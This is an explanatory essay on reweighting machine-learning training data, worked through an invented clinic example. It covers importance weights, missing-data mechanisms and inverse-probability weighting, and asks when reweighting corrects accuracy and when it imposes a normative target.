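# When reweighting training data corrects accuracy and when it imposes values

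## Training data, target distributions and weights

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others when a machine-learning model learns from them. Developers use it when certain people, outcomes or kinds of text are scarce in their data. For example, a hospital may have few records from one ethnic group, a bank may have few cases of fraud, and a language-model developer may have little text in Icelandic. Survey researchers have long weighted respondents in the same way. Pew Research Center's *2026 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2026) describes weights for a survey of US adults that first account for people's unequal chances of selection. A step called raking then adjusts the weights until the sample matches benchmarks for the whole population.

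Reweighting can bring training data closer to a population that exists, or move it towards a mix of people or outcomes that someone thinks ought to exist. Telling these apart requires some statistics, starting with how a model learns.

### Learning from an average

A training example pairs inputs, such as a patient's age and symptoms, with the outcome to predict, such as whether the patient is ill. The model uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into a prediction, and a loss function measures how far each prediction falls from the recorded outcome. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss over all the examples. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, call this average the empirical error, and minimising it is usually called empirical risk minimisation.

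When the examples come from two groups, the average splits into two parts:

average error = (share of A × average error in A) + (share of B × average error in B)

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient, which guides each adjustment of the parameters, splits in the same way. Each group therefore influences the adjustments in proportion to its share of the examples. Suppose A supplies 90% of the examples and B 10%, and an adjustment would lower the error in A by 1 percentage point but raise it in B by 5. The average error would fall by 0.4 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5), so the adjustment would count as an improvement. If B supplied 30% of the examples, the same adjustment would raise the average error by 0.8 points.

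Wang and colleagues found an extreme imbalance in data for the automated scoring of school science tests. High-scoring answers by students still learning English made up about 3.76% of those students' answers and less than 1% of all answers. A model trained on such data learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other students' work, and it tends to score English learners' strong answers too low.

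A small share of the training data does not always harm a model's accuracy on a group, however. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained partly trained models on several kinds of data, including chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They kept the size of each added training set fixed and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The slope of accuracy against share ranged from 0 to 0.14. On chest X-rays, the model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the added training included any. On skin images, it was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if the added training included none from that source. They suggest that a group's share matters more when the model's internal representation already separates that group from the rest. The evidence for this explanation is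 mostly correlational, but the spread in the results is enough to show that a group's share alone does not determine how accurate a model will be on that group.

### The clinic example

In an invented population, 70% of people are in group A and 30% are in group B. A certain illness affects 10% of people in A and 20% of people in B. These illness rates are the groups' base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. The base rate for the whole population is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%.

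A clinic wants a model that predicts the illness, but only 100 of its 1,000 records come from B, and the other 900 come from A. If illness is as common among the recorded members of each group as in the group at large, the files contain 90 ill people from A and 20 from B, so illness appears to affect 11% of people. Real health records can underrepresent groups in a similar way. Dalrymple (2026), in *Real World Evidence Versus Randomised Controlled Trials*, cites research in which people from minority ethnic groups were less likely to seek healthcare, so electronic records underrepresent them.

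Two terms describe the mismatch. The training distribution is the distribution from which the available examples in fact came, here 90% A and 10% B. The target distribution is the one on which the model is meant to do well, or which its outputs are meant to match, here 70% A and 30% B. An importance weight is the ratio between them:

w = P_target / P_train

P_target is the probability of an example under the target distribution, and P_train is its probability under the training distribution. When the two distributions differ only in the sizes of the groups, *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives the weight as a group's share of the population divided by its share of the training data. The weight is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, for A and 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 for B.

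| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ill people among them | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Importance weight | 0.78 | 3 | |
| Records after weighting | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Ill people after weighting | 70 | 60 | 130 |

After weighting, the files show 130 ill people in 1,000, which matches the population's rate of 13%. During training, the developer multiplies each record's loss by its weight before averaging. The effect is easiest to see in a model that must give everyone the same probability of illness. If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the model learns the average outcome, which is 11% without weights and 13% with them. A model that is given each patient's group could learn 10% for A and 20% for B with or without weights. Weights matter most when a single rule must compromise between the two groups.

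Kimura and Hino trace the use of reweighting to correct for mismatched training data to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. They trace the underlying technique, computing an average under one distribution from samples of another, to work from the early 1950s. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes reweighting as a "principled and widely adopted strategy" when the training and test distributions differ.

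Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because each record from B now counts three times. If chance had put 25 ill people among the clinic's 100 records from B instead of 20, the unweighted figure would have risen by half a percentage point and the weighted one by one and a half. Rolf and colleagues warn that estimates become unstable when a group is very scarce and its weight is therefore large. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, find that with limited data it can be better to set the weights partway between the training shares and the target shares. In the clinic, that would mean giving B a total weight between 10% and 30%.

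### Why data go missing

The calculation assumed that the 100 people from B in the files resemble the rest of B. Whether they do depends on why the others are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians now sort such processes into three categories, and the textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the three categories with a weighing scale.

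Data are missing completely at random when every value has the same chance of being missing. For example, a scale whose batteries run out will miss some readings, regardless of what the objects weigh.

Data are missing at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing values once the recorded variables are known. For example, a scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone records the surface each time, and failures on the same surface happen by chance, the readings are missing at random.

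Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the recorded variables. For example, if a scale tends to fail under heavy objects, the remaining readings make the objects look lighter on average than they are, and the problem may be hard to notice.

The term "missing at random" is confusing because data can meet the definition even when the people with data differ greatly from the people without. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) uses the example of blood pressure in routine health records. Doctors measure it more often in older patients and in those with heart disease, so the patients with no reading probably have lower blood pressure on average. The readings can still be missing at random if, among patients alike in age and heart disease,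 the unrecorded pressures resemble the recorded ones. Body mass index is a harder case because a doctor can see that a patient is overweight and may weigh the patient for that reason. Whether the index is recorded then depends on its value, even among patients whose records otherwise look alike.

No test on the data set can establish that values are missing at random, because the test would need the missing values. Bhaskaran and Smeeth say the assumption must rest on background knowledge. Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information*, make the same point about training data and give the example of a lender that must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant would default.

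These categories also cover people who never enter the data. The selection mechanism is the process that determines who enters. Suppose the clinic's population is 10,000, so its files hold 900 of the 7,000 people in A and 100 of the 3,000 in B. A member of A had about a 13% chance of entering, and a member of B about 3%. If only group membership affected those chances, the absent people are missing at random given their group, and the weights 0.78 and 3 correct the imbalance exactly. If ill members of B come to the clinic more readily than healthy ones, B's records contain too many ill people, and a weight of 3 triples that excess along with the rest of B's records.

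### Other ways to change the proportions

Weighting is one of several ways to raise B's share of the training data to 30%. The clinic could instead collect 286 more records from B, which would bring B to 386 of 1,286. It could also copy records from B until there were 386 of them, generate 286 artificial patients for B, or discard 667 records from A.

In *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, a survey and benchmark of methods for imbalanced data, Liu and Luo (2026) note that repeated copies add little information and can lead a model to fit the quirks of a few records, while discarding records can remove informative ones. They class cost weights, which penalise some errors more heavily, as a method that leaves the training distribution unchanged, unlike copying. But a record with a weight of three contributes as much to the average loss that training minimises as three copies of it would. Rolf and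 colleagues found that weighting helped when a group was scarce, but that starting with a well-proportioned data set helped more.

Synthetic examples introduce an assumption of their own. Some methods place new points between neighbouring examples of the scarce kind. Wang and colleagues instead took the scientific content of high-scoring answers by other students, had a language model rewrite it in the style of English learners, and used a second model to filter out results that did not look authentic. This improved fairness about as much as adding more real answers did. But the method assumes that content can be cleanly separated from style, and the added answers are guesses about what the English learners missing from the data would have written.

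Developers change the proportions of outcomes as well as those of groups of people. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed models that predict the results of surgery. Of the studies that dealt with imbalance, 45 (65.2%) rebalanced their data in this way, and most of those added examples of the rare outcome. If the clinic copied its ill patients' files until they made up half the total, its model would train on a base rate of 50%, which doesn't match the rate in any part of the population.

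For language models, the units being weighted are kinds of text. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for multilingual models, which raises each language's share of the text to the power 1/T and then rescales the shares to add up to one. T = 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and a larger T makes them more equal. If two languages have shares of 90% and 10%, the smaller share rises to about 18% at T = 1.43, the setting used for mBERT, and to about 34% at T = 3.33, the setting used for XLM-R. Text can also be weighted by quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training data with several copies of the top 5% of web text, ranked by quality, and one copy of the other web text used. According to Chen and colleagues, such mixtures are usually designed to lower error on a chosen evaluation set, and they are not based on a census of text.

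### Where the target comes from

Each of these changes implies a target distribution, even if nobody has written it down. Rolf and colleagues show that, for groups, the target can be recovered by multiplying each group's weight by its share of the data and rescaling the results to sum to 100%. In the clinic's files, where B makes up 10% of the records, using each B record three times and each A record once implies a target in which B is 25%. Leaving the files as they are implies a target in which B is 10%.

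Wanting "representative" data doesn't settle which target to use. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes a sample that mimics the target population from one that covers the full range of possible inputs. The clinic would want 30% of its sample from B to mimic the population, but might want 50% to cover the range of inputs. At 50%, the weights become 0.56 and 5, and the weighted share of ill people becomes 15%. The calculation works equally well with either target.

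Asiaee and Aryan use an example similar to the clinic's, in which a minority makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the region where a hospital model will operate. They assume that the target shares are known, "e.g., from census data or policy specification". Their mathematics is the same for either source, but the sources can supply different kinds of target. A census supplies a factual target, which describes a real population and can be contradicted by evidence about it. The target in a policy may instead be normative, adopted because people believe things ought to be that way.

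Suppose that a census puts B at 30% of the clinic's population. The clinic applies weights of 0.78 and 3 and estimates that 13% of the population is ill. This is an accuracy correction, a change meant to reduce error on a stated factual target. Now suppose instead that the census puts B at 20%, so that 12% of the population is ill, but the clinic's board decides that B should count for 30% because the clinic neglected it for years. The weights and the estimate are the same as before. This is value imposition, a change that moves the data towards a normative target. The term applies even if the board has excellent reasons and states them openly. Because the records, the formula and the trained model are the same in both cases, distinguishing them requires information from outside the arithmetic.

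## What it means to call a data set biased

In the clinic example, the weighted records are the same whether the clinic follows a census or its board's decision. One critic could call those records biased and another could call them unbiased, and both could be right, because "biased" has no definite meaning until someone says what the records should match.

### Deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, such as the true rate of an illness in a population, or a moral, legal or social norm. As an example, they cite US figures in which women held 7.8% of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% of jobs in speech and language pathology. Both shares are statistically biased relative to the whole population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the distribution of jobs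 ought to be and on how the imbalance arose. Danks and London suggest that an imbalance is more likely to reflect discrimination when it disadvantages women, given the history of discrimination against women at work, but they don't rule out that something unfair keeps men out of speech pathology.

Data can also meet one statistical standard and fail another. If a company trains a self-driving car only in Pittsburgh, the car may learn local driving customs. Its training data may be unbiased relative to driving in Pittsburgh but biased relative to driving in the United States, so whether the data are good enough depends on where the company plans to use the car. Similarly, the clinic's 1,000 files correctly describe the people who use the clinic, 11% of whom are ill, but are biased as a description of the wider population of 10,000, where the rate is 13%.

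The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* applies this reasoning to tests. An SAT score is an unbiased measure of how well someone takes the SAT, and can be biased only as a measure of something else, such as how well the person will do at university. The article's main example is word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. In embeddings trained on large bodies of English text, men's names lie closer to words about careers and women's names to words about family. A scholar tracking male and female characters through three centuries of novels needs those associations, but an employer who uses the same embeddings to rate how professional a CV sounds could mark women down because of their names.

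Fazelpour and Danks (2021, *Algorithmic bias*) add that the deviation must be systematic. The clinic's records from B are biased if they contain too many ill people because ill people come to the clinic more readily, since later batches will tend to err the same way. A chance excess isn't a bias, because the next batch could err in the other direction.

Statistical and moral standards can also conflict. Danks and London imagine a model that will help allocate healthcare and so affect people's future health. If health is unjustly distributed now, the developers might train the model on the distribution they want to bring about. They would be using statistically biased data to make the model unbiased by a moral standard. This is value imposition, and Danks and London allow that developers could have good reason for it.

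### Disputes over the word

Philosophers disagree about whether bias is a fault by definition. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) compares two accounts. Thomas Kelly holds that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, which is close to the definition above. Johnson and Louise Antony start from the fact that any body of evidence fits more than one conclusion. On their account, a bias is whatever leads a mind or a machine to one of those conclusions rather than another. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which is why people see bumps and hollows in a flat picture with the right shading. Machine-learning researchers similarly use "inductive bias" for the assumptions an algorithm needs to predict anything about new cases.

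If Johnson and Antony are right, every trained model is biased, so we can't use the word alone to distinguish a clinic that follows the census from one that follows its board. *The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony 2022) distinguishes good biases from bad ones by where they operate. A stage magician who uses a bent coin does nothing wrong, but a gambler who uses it against people who think it is fair cheats them. Similarly, when the census puts B at 20% of the population, the clinic does no harm by using the board's weights in a planning exercise that openly gives B extra importance. But publishing the resulting 13% as the population's illness rate would be misleading, because the true rate is 12%.

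Kelly's account explains why people argue about bias so often. Two people who agree on all the facts about a data set can still disagree about which norm it should meet. But Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book, describes an awkward case for the account, in which a basketball referee makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often. The referee departs systematically from the rules but seems incompetent, not biased. Statisticians use the word more broadly. If a test missed one ill person in five in both A and B, they would call the resulting estimate of the illness rate biased, even though the test favoured neither group.

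Kelly distinguishes a critical sense of "bias" from a neutral one, which allows the word to be used without criticism. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the neutral sense, and Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, replies that using the word without criticism is not always a misuse. The dispute matters in practice because listeners tend to hear criticism even when a speaker means none.

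Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, describe a bank whose algorithm grants fewer loans to members of an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while others would call it biased because it makes an unjust inequality worse. In their view, calling it biased in a law, a guideline or a campaign demands that the bank address the disparity, and nobody should press such a demand if others could reasonably reject it. They argue that common definitions of algorithmic bias fail this condition because they assume that justice requires some form of equality and that any contribution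 to an unjust outcome is wrong.

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, have nearly the opposite worry, that the neutral definition weakens complaints about injustice. If every deviation from any standard is a bias, bias can never disappear, and a company can dismiss requests for unbiased algorithms as impossible by definition. Edenberg and Wood accept that people disagree about justice, but they point to wide agreement that, for example, racial discrimination is wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues set a high bar for reasonable disagreement, so the two papers differ mainly over how much people agree on. People may agree that a lender should not reject applicants because of their race without agreeing about a lender that accurately predicts the effects of other people's discrimination.

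Both worries are easier to handle when speakers say which standard they are using. Researchers can check the claim "These records contain too few people from B to describe the population" against a census. "This model passes on the effects of discrimination in housing" is a moral complaint with factual parts, and a company cannot answer it by showing that its sample was representative.

### Unrepresentative samples and unjust worlds

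Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish two problems that people often call "biased data". Representation bias occurs when the data contain too few examples from part of the population the model will serve, so the model performs poorly on that part. Historical bias occurs when the data describe the world accurately but the world conflicts with the values the model should carry forward.

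ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, illustrates representation bias. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite research in which a model trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising several categories, including bridegrooms, in pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India. Their example of historical bias is an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women led 5% of the companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US firms. Search results with 5% women would have matched that figure, but Google changed its results to show a higher proportion. Suresh and Guttag say the people affected should help decide whether an accurate result does enough harm to justify such a change. For generated pictures, there may be no agreed population to compare the results with.

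In the clinic, the shortage of records from B is a representation bias, and weights of 0.78 and 3 correct it if the recorded people are typical of their groups. Suppose illness is twice as common in B because the city let B's housing decay. This is a historical bias, and the weights do not remove it, since 20% of B's weighted records still belong to ill people. The clinic could make the illness rate in the data 10% for both groups by halving the weight of B's ill records and multiplying the weight of its healthy records by 1.125. But 600 of B's 3,000 members are ill, and a model trained on those data would predict only 300. The clinic would then plan for half the patients it needed to treat, and B's housing would not improve.

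What a model should learn therefore depends on how people will use its output, as well as on whether the data reflect an injustice. Few people use an image search to count chief executives, so showing more women sacrifices little accuracy that anyone relies on. Fazelpour and Danks give a case in which the same predictions could do harm or good. If racism at a university makes students from minorities less likely to succeed, a model trained on past students will predict lower success for similar future students. The university could use those predictions to turn applicants away or to decide who gets extra support.

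People also disagree about whether historical bias is a defect in data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* raises the question of whether developers' duties about data are purely epistemic, meaning that the data need only be accurate and representative. If so, nothing is wrong with the university's records, and any objection must be to the university or to its use of the model. If developers also have a duty not to prolong unfairness, they may need to change data even when it is accurate.

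Representation bias can occur even in a sample that matches the population. Suresh and Guttag point out that when a group makes up 5% of the population, such a sample may still contain too few members of the group for a model to learn from. A developer can collect extra examples from the group and then weight it back down to 5%, which gives the model more to learn from while keeping the real population as the target.

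### Three claims behind a set of weights

Anyone who reweights data claims, at least implicitly, that the data should serve a particular population or goal (the target), that the data differ from that target, and that the weights remove the difference. The table sets out these three claims for the two versions of the clinic.

| | Clinic follows a census that puts B at 30% | Board overrides a census that puts B at 20% |
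|---|---|---|
| Target | The population as it is | B counts for 30%, because the clinic neglected it |
| Gap | B is 10% of the files and 30% of the population | B is 10% of the files and ought to count for 30% |
| Weights | 0.78 and 3 make the files match the population | 0.78 and 3 give B a share of 30% |

Once the target is fixed, the claims about the gap and the weights are factual in both columns. The clinic that follows the census could be wrong about the gap if a better count put B at 25%. It could be wrong about the weights if a random survey found that only 12% of B was ill. Of the recorded members of B, 20% are ill, so they would then not be typical of the group. The board can make factual mistakes too. If it counted each record from B twice and each record from A once, B would supply 200 of 1,100 weighted records, or about 18%, and the board would miss its target.

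A factual claim may still be hard to check. Two experts may judge the gap differently because the clinic's files don't show whether the absent members of B resemble the recorded ones. They disagree about what is true of B, which a good enough survey could settle, but no survey could establish whether past neglect entitles B to be given more weight.

The board's case also shows why it helps to ask whether a target distribution is the goal itself or a means to another goal. The board wants to make up for years of neglect, and presumably doesn't value the 30% figure for its own sake. Counting B as 30% raises the estimated illness rate from 12% to 13%, which might bring the clinic a larger budget without sending any of the money to B. If the goal is better care for B, whether these weights help is a factual question, and the board may be wrong about it.

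### The objection that every target is a value choice

A critic could accept this analysis and say that it gives the game away. If the other two claims become factual only after someone has chosen a target, values came in at the start. The critic's argument has three premises:

1. Weights need a target.
2. Nothing in a data set determines its target.
3. Choosing a target is a value judgement.

The critic concludes that all reweighting imposes values, and therefore that the clinic that reweights its data to match the census has no better claim to accuracy than the clinic that reweights as its board directs.

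The first premise follows from the formula for importance weights, and even using data without weights implies a target. The second premise is also sound, because researchers could use the clinic's 1,000 records to study its patients, its population or the whole country, and nothing in the records is a reason to prefer one of these uses.

For the third premise, the critic can draw on Fazelpour and Danks, who reject the idea that algorithms are neutral and that only their uses deserve moral judgement. They argue that developers who build an algorithm for a decision treat that decision as important enough to make with an algorithm, and that developers who train it to succeed on a chosen measure treat some kinds of success as more important than others. The clinic's choice fits this description. It models the people around it because it is responsible for their health, which is a moral reason.

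The premises are true, but the conclusion relies on a wider sense of "imposes values" than the one that separates the two clinics. Values can guide the choice of a question without determining its answer. The clinic had partly moral reasons for asking how many people in its population are ill, but its answer of 13% came from the census and the records, and different data would have produced a different answer, whatever the clinic wanted. Similarly, a government may decide to measure unemployment because it cares about poverty, and its statisticians can still count the unemployed wrongly. In the board's version, by contrast, a value determines B's share itself, keeping it at 30% when the census figure is 20%.

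The wider sense also makes it harder to criticise anyone. Antony describes a similar problem in feminist philosophy, which she calls the bias paradox. Some feminist critics argued that nobody can be impartial and that impartiality is a bad ideal, but they also objected to male bias in scholarship. If impartiality is a bad ideal, it becomes hard to say what is wrong with being partial. Likewise, a critic who holds that all weights impose values to the same degree has no grounds for singling out weights that misstate B's share of the population. Fazelpour and Danks take the more moderate view that the choices behind an algorithm are not arbitrary, because some fit the context and purpose better than others, and they ask developers to state the values involved.

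This reply preserves the distinction between the two clinics, but the critic's argument still applies to several choices, even when the target is a real population.

The clinic has to choose which groups to weight by. It used membership of A and B, but it could also have used age, income or distance from the clinic. It is a factual question which of these affect both illness and the chance of entering the files, but someone has to decide which groups are worth checking for errors. If the clinic never records income, it may not discover that its model does badly on poor patients.

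Building a data set also requires someone to choose categories, such as which ethnic groups a census form lists or how severe a patient's symptoms must be to count as illness. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that wants to predict "student success", which it could measure by grades, by the respect of other students or by salary after graduation. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, first-year grades will make them look less likely to succeed than second-year grades would, even if both sets of grades are accurate.

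Finally, the clinic has to choose a loss function. Suppose it needs a yes-or-no prediction and knows only each patient's group. If the clinic treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, the model that minimises the loss will flag nobody, because most people are healthy, even in group B. If it treats a missed illness as ten times worse, the model will flag everyone. The population and the importance weights are the same in both cases, and the clinic could not determine from a census which loss is right.

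According to Fazelpour and Danks, disagreements of this kind are harder to avoid in machine learning than in politics. People with different values can sometimes support the same policy, but different values almost always require different training objectives, which lead to different models. The clinic is an unusual case because the facts in its census and the values of its board happen to lead to the same weights.

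### Three questions to ask about weights

The reply also assumes that the developer chose the question before seeing which answer it would give. That may not be so. A clinic that wants more funding could notice that its patients have an illness rate of 11% and its population a rate of 13%, and choose the population for that reason. The number would still be accurate for the population, but the clinic would have picked the question to get the answer. Three questions help to tell such cases apart:

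- Can the developer describe the target without mentioning the result wanted?
- Could evidence about the world show the weights to be wrong?
- Would the developer change the weights if it did?

Answering yes to all three questions suggests that the reweighting is an accuracy correction. A target such as "the adults who live in this district" passes the first question, but "a population in which both groups are equally ill" fails unless such a population exists and the model is meant for it. The second question is about the world because arithmetic can expose mistakes in any weights, including the board's. The third helps identify developers who describe a normative target in factual language. For example, if the clinic's board had cited an old census to justify its 30%, then kept that figure when a new census reported 20%, keeping it would show that the census was never the reason.

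Outsiders usually can't observe what a developer would do, but they can look at what it did when earlier evidence went against it, or ask it to write down before training what evidence would make it change the weights. The answers only classify the weights, so the board might fail on the third question and still be right to favour B.

The easiest case is a health model whose developer weights patients' records to match a census. The developer can describe the target as the people the census counted, without mentioning any rate of illness. A new census, or a survey that found people the census had missed, could show that the weights were wrong. If the developer would then update them, the reweighting is an accuracy correction. It may still fail, for example if illness affects who enters the records, but that would be an error in describing the population, not a value judgement.

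The answer is less clear for a photo set balanced 50/50 by sex. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women until the set has equal numbers of each sex, and the detector gets better at recognising women's smiles. If about half of the detector's users are women, the even split matches the users, and the engineer could defend it with a count of them. If only 30% are women, she needs another reason for the split.

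Her reason might be that the detector should work equally well for both sexes. Giving that goal priority over the lowest average error across all users is a value judgement, but whether a 50/50 set achieves it is a matter of fact. She could be wrong about that, since in experiments by Alloula and colleagues a group's share of the data sometimes made no difference to accuracy. If she would move to 60% women when tests still showed more missed smiles on women, the 50% is only a means. If she would keep it whatever the tests showed, because she thinks a photo set ought to contain equal numbers of men and women, then 50/50 is itself her goal. Extra pictures of women could still make the detector more accurate, because its task is to recognise smiles, not to estimate how many women there are. But a 50/50 set of pictures of Fortune 500 chief executives would mislead people who took it as a record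 of who held those jobs.

The hiring model is the hardest of the three. Suppose a firm hired 20 of every 100 male applicants and 10 of every 100 female applicants, and trains a model on those decisions. If the target is the firm's past behaviour, the data are unbiased and need no weights. A historian of the firm might want that model. But the firm probably wants to know who would do the job well, and its past decisions are only a stand-in for that. Suresh and Guttag describe a developer who collects many more examples of women for such a model and finds that its behaviour doesn't change, because the new examples come with the same kind of human ratings. The firm's records also don't show how the rejected applicants would have performed, which Fazelpour and Danks call the selective labels problem.

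The developer might instead count each hired woman twice and each rejected woman 0.89 times, so that the weighted records show a hiring rate of 20% for both sexes. We can't tell from the weights alone why the developer chose them. The developer may believe that the firm underrated women and should have hired 20% of them by the standard it applied to men. Experts could test this by rating the old applications again with the names removed. If they found that 15% of the women met the standard, the weights should change to 1.5 for hired women and 0.94 for rejected ones. A developer who would make that change is trying to correct accuracy, though the correction is shaky because the weights assume that the women the firm wrongly rejected resemble the women it hired. But if the developer would keep the hiring rates equal whatever the experts found, equality is a normative target, which new ratings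 can neither support nor refute.

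## When weighting recovers the target population

A clinic that weights its records to match a census is trying to improve accuracy, but this can fail. The weighted records represent the population only if the way people entered the records meets certain conditions. Even then, weighting makes estimates noisier and may not change the trained model.

### Why the weighted average equals the target average

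Suppose that the recorded members of each group have the same mix of inputs and outcomes as the group's members in the target distribution. Any given model then has the same average loss within each group under both distributions. Write L(g) for that loss, P_train(g) for the group's share of the training distribution and P_target(g) for its share of the target distribution. The weighted average loss in training is the sum, over all groups, of

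P_train(g) × [P_target(g) / P_train(g)] × L(g)

The training share cancels and leaves the sum of P_target(g) × L(g), which is the average loss under the target distribution. If the clinic's model has an average loss of 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, its unweighted average loss over the files is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12. With weights of 0.78 and 3, the average becomes 0.16, which is the model's average loss in a population that is 70% A and 30% B.

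The cancellation also works when each example has its own weight, so people don't need to be sorted into groups. Byrd and Lipton (2018) give this general form in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* It applies to the average of any quantity, not only a loss. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, add that every kind of example that can occur under the target distribution must also be possible under the training distribution. Otherwise the weight would require division by zero.

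The proof holds for a normative target, such as the board's, as well as for a factual one.

### Weights from the chance of entering the data

The same weights can come from the selection mechanism. Let S = 1 mark a person who entered the data, and let V stand for the recorded variables that affect entry, such as group membership. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of V among the people who entered:

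P(V | S=1) = P(V) × P(S=1 | V) / P(S=1)

The importance weight is P(V) divided by P(V | S=1), so

w = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | V)

A person's weight is the overall chance of entering the data divided by the chance for people like them. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. In the clinic's population of 10,000, the chance is 10% overall, about 12.9% for A and 3.3% for B, so the weights are again 0.78 and 3.

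Written this way, the weight is a claim about how often real people entered the files, so evidence can contradict it. If the census puts B at 20% of the population, B has 2,000 members. Only 100 of them entered the files, so their chance of entering was 5% and their weight should be 2. A board that keeps a weight of 3 can defend it as a policy, but no longer as a correction for who entered the files.

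Boeken and colleagues state two conditions for these weights to work. Under independence, once V is known, entry has no connection with the outcome or with anything else that affects the loss. Under positivity, every kind of person in the population has some chance of entering. Both conditions appear in the proof, where the sums run over the values v of V:

average of w × loss among recorded people
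= Σ P(v | S=1) × w(v) × (average loss among recorded people with V = v)
= Σ P(v) × (average loss among recorded people with V = v)
= Σ P(v) × (average loss among all people with V = v)

The step to the third line replaces the recorded mix of people with the population's mix, which requires positivity. The step to the last line replaces the recorded people of each kind with all people of that kind, which requires independence. The last line is the average loss in the population.

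### When the weights leave out a cause of entry

Independence can fail because the clinic has left something out of V. Suppose that half of B's 3,000 members live near the clinic and half live far away, and that 10% of those nearby and 30% of those far away are ill. The rate for B as a whole is still 20%. But 80 of the 100 records from B belong to people who live nearby, because those far away find it hard to travel. B's records therefore include 8 ill people from nearby and 6 from far away, which gives an illness rate of 14%.

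A weight of 3 for everyone in B counts those 14 ill people as 42. Adding the 70 from A, the clinic would estimate that 11.2% of the population is ill, even though B's total weight matches the census. If the clinic adds distance to V, the weights become 1.875 for B's nearby members and 7.5 for the distant ones. The weighted number of ill people in B rises to 8 × 1.875 + 6 × 7.5 = 60, and the estimate returns to 13%.

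The variables in V need not be inputs to the finished model. Boeken and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a costly CT scan partly because a patient looks pale or slurs their words. Researchers who want to predict the scan's result from digital records alone could ask doctors to note those signs during data collection. They could then use the notes to calculate weights and train a model that doesn't take the notes as inputs. Boeken and colleagues call such variables privileged information.

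Estimating the chance of entry also requires data on people who did not enter. If only the scan result is missing, the hospital already has this data in the records of patients who weren't scanned, but if people are missing entirely, it needs an outside source. Boeken and colleagues discuss a data set on cervical cancer from a hospital in Caracas, where women may have come for tests because they had symptoms. Researchers could correct for this by sending a questionnaire about symptoms to a random sample of the population, which would be far less intrusive than biopsies. But adding symptoms or distance to V helps only if entry has no further connection with the outcome, so weighting by such variables may not be enough when illness itself brings people in.

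### When some people cannot enter the data

When positivity fails, some people have no chance of appearing in the clinic's records, so the clinic cannot weight them. Suppose that 600 of B's 3,000 members are housebound and never visit. Of these, 40% are ill, compared with 15% of the other 2,400, so the rate for B is again 20%. The clinic's records from B come only from people who can travel, and about 15% of them are ill. Weighting those records up to B's full size gives an estimate of 11.5% for the population instead of 13%. The omission is easy to miss because the weighted group totals match the census.

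A developer who knows about the housebound has to measure some of them or assume something about them. Boeken and colleagues compare weighting with other ways of training a model in a simulation of 400 cases. Of these, 123 had a recorded outcome, and almost none of those had high values of the input. They gave the weighted model each case's true chance of entering the training data and limited the most extreme weights. Its mean squared error was 12 within the range of the recorded inputs and 138 beyond it. Over the whole range, its error was 40, worse than an unweighted model's 24.

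A method called repeated regression had an error of about 9. It learns how the outcome depends on the input and the privileged information together, uses that relationship to fill in an outcome for everyone, and trains the final model on the completed data. The simulation favoured this method because the relationship was linear and continued to hold where no outcomes had been recorded. Filling in outcomes for the housebound would likewise depend on assuming that some pattern found among the clinic's visitors applies to them.

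Very small chances of entry cause a milder form of the same problem. If people of some kind have a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the data, and the overall chance is 1 in 10, each of their records receives a weight of 100. Developers often cap such weights, which is called clipping. The capped weights no longer match the target exactly, but a single odd record distorts the result less.

### Weights in surveys

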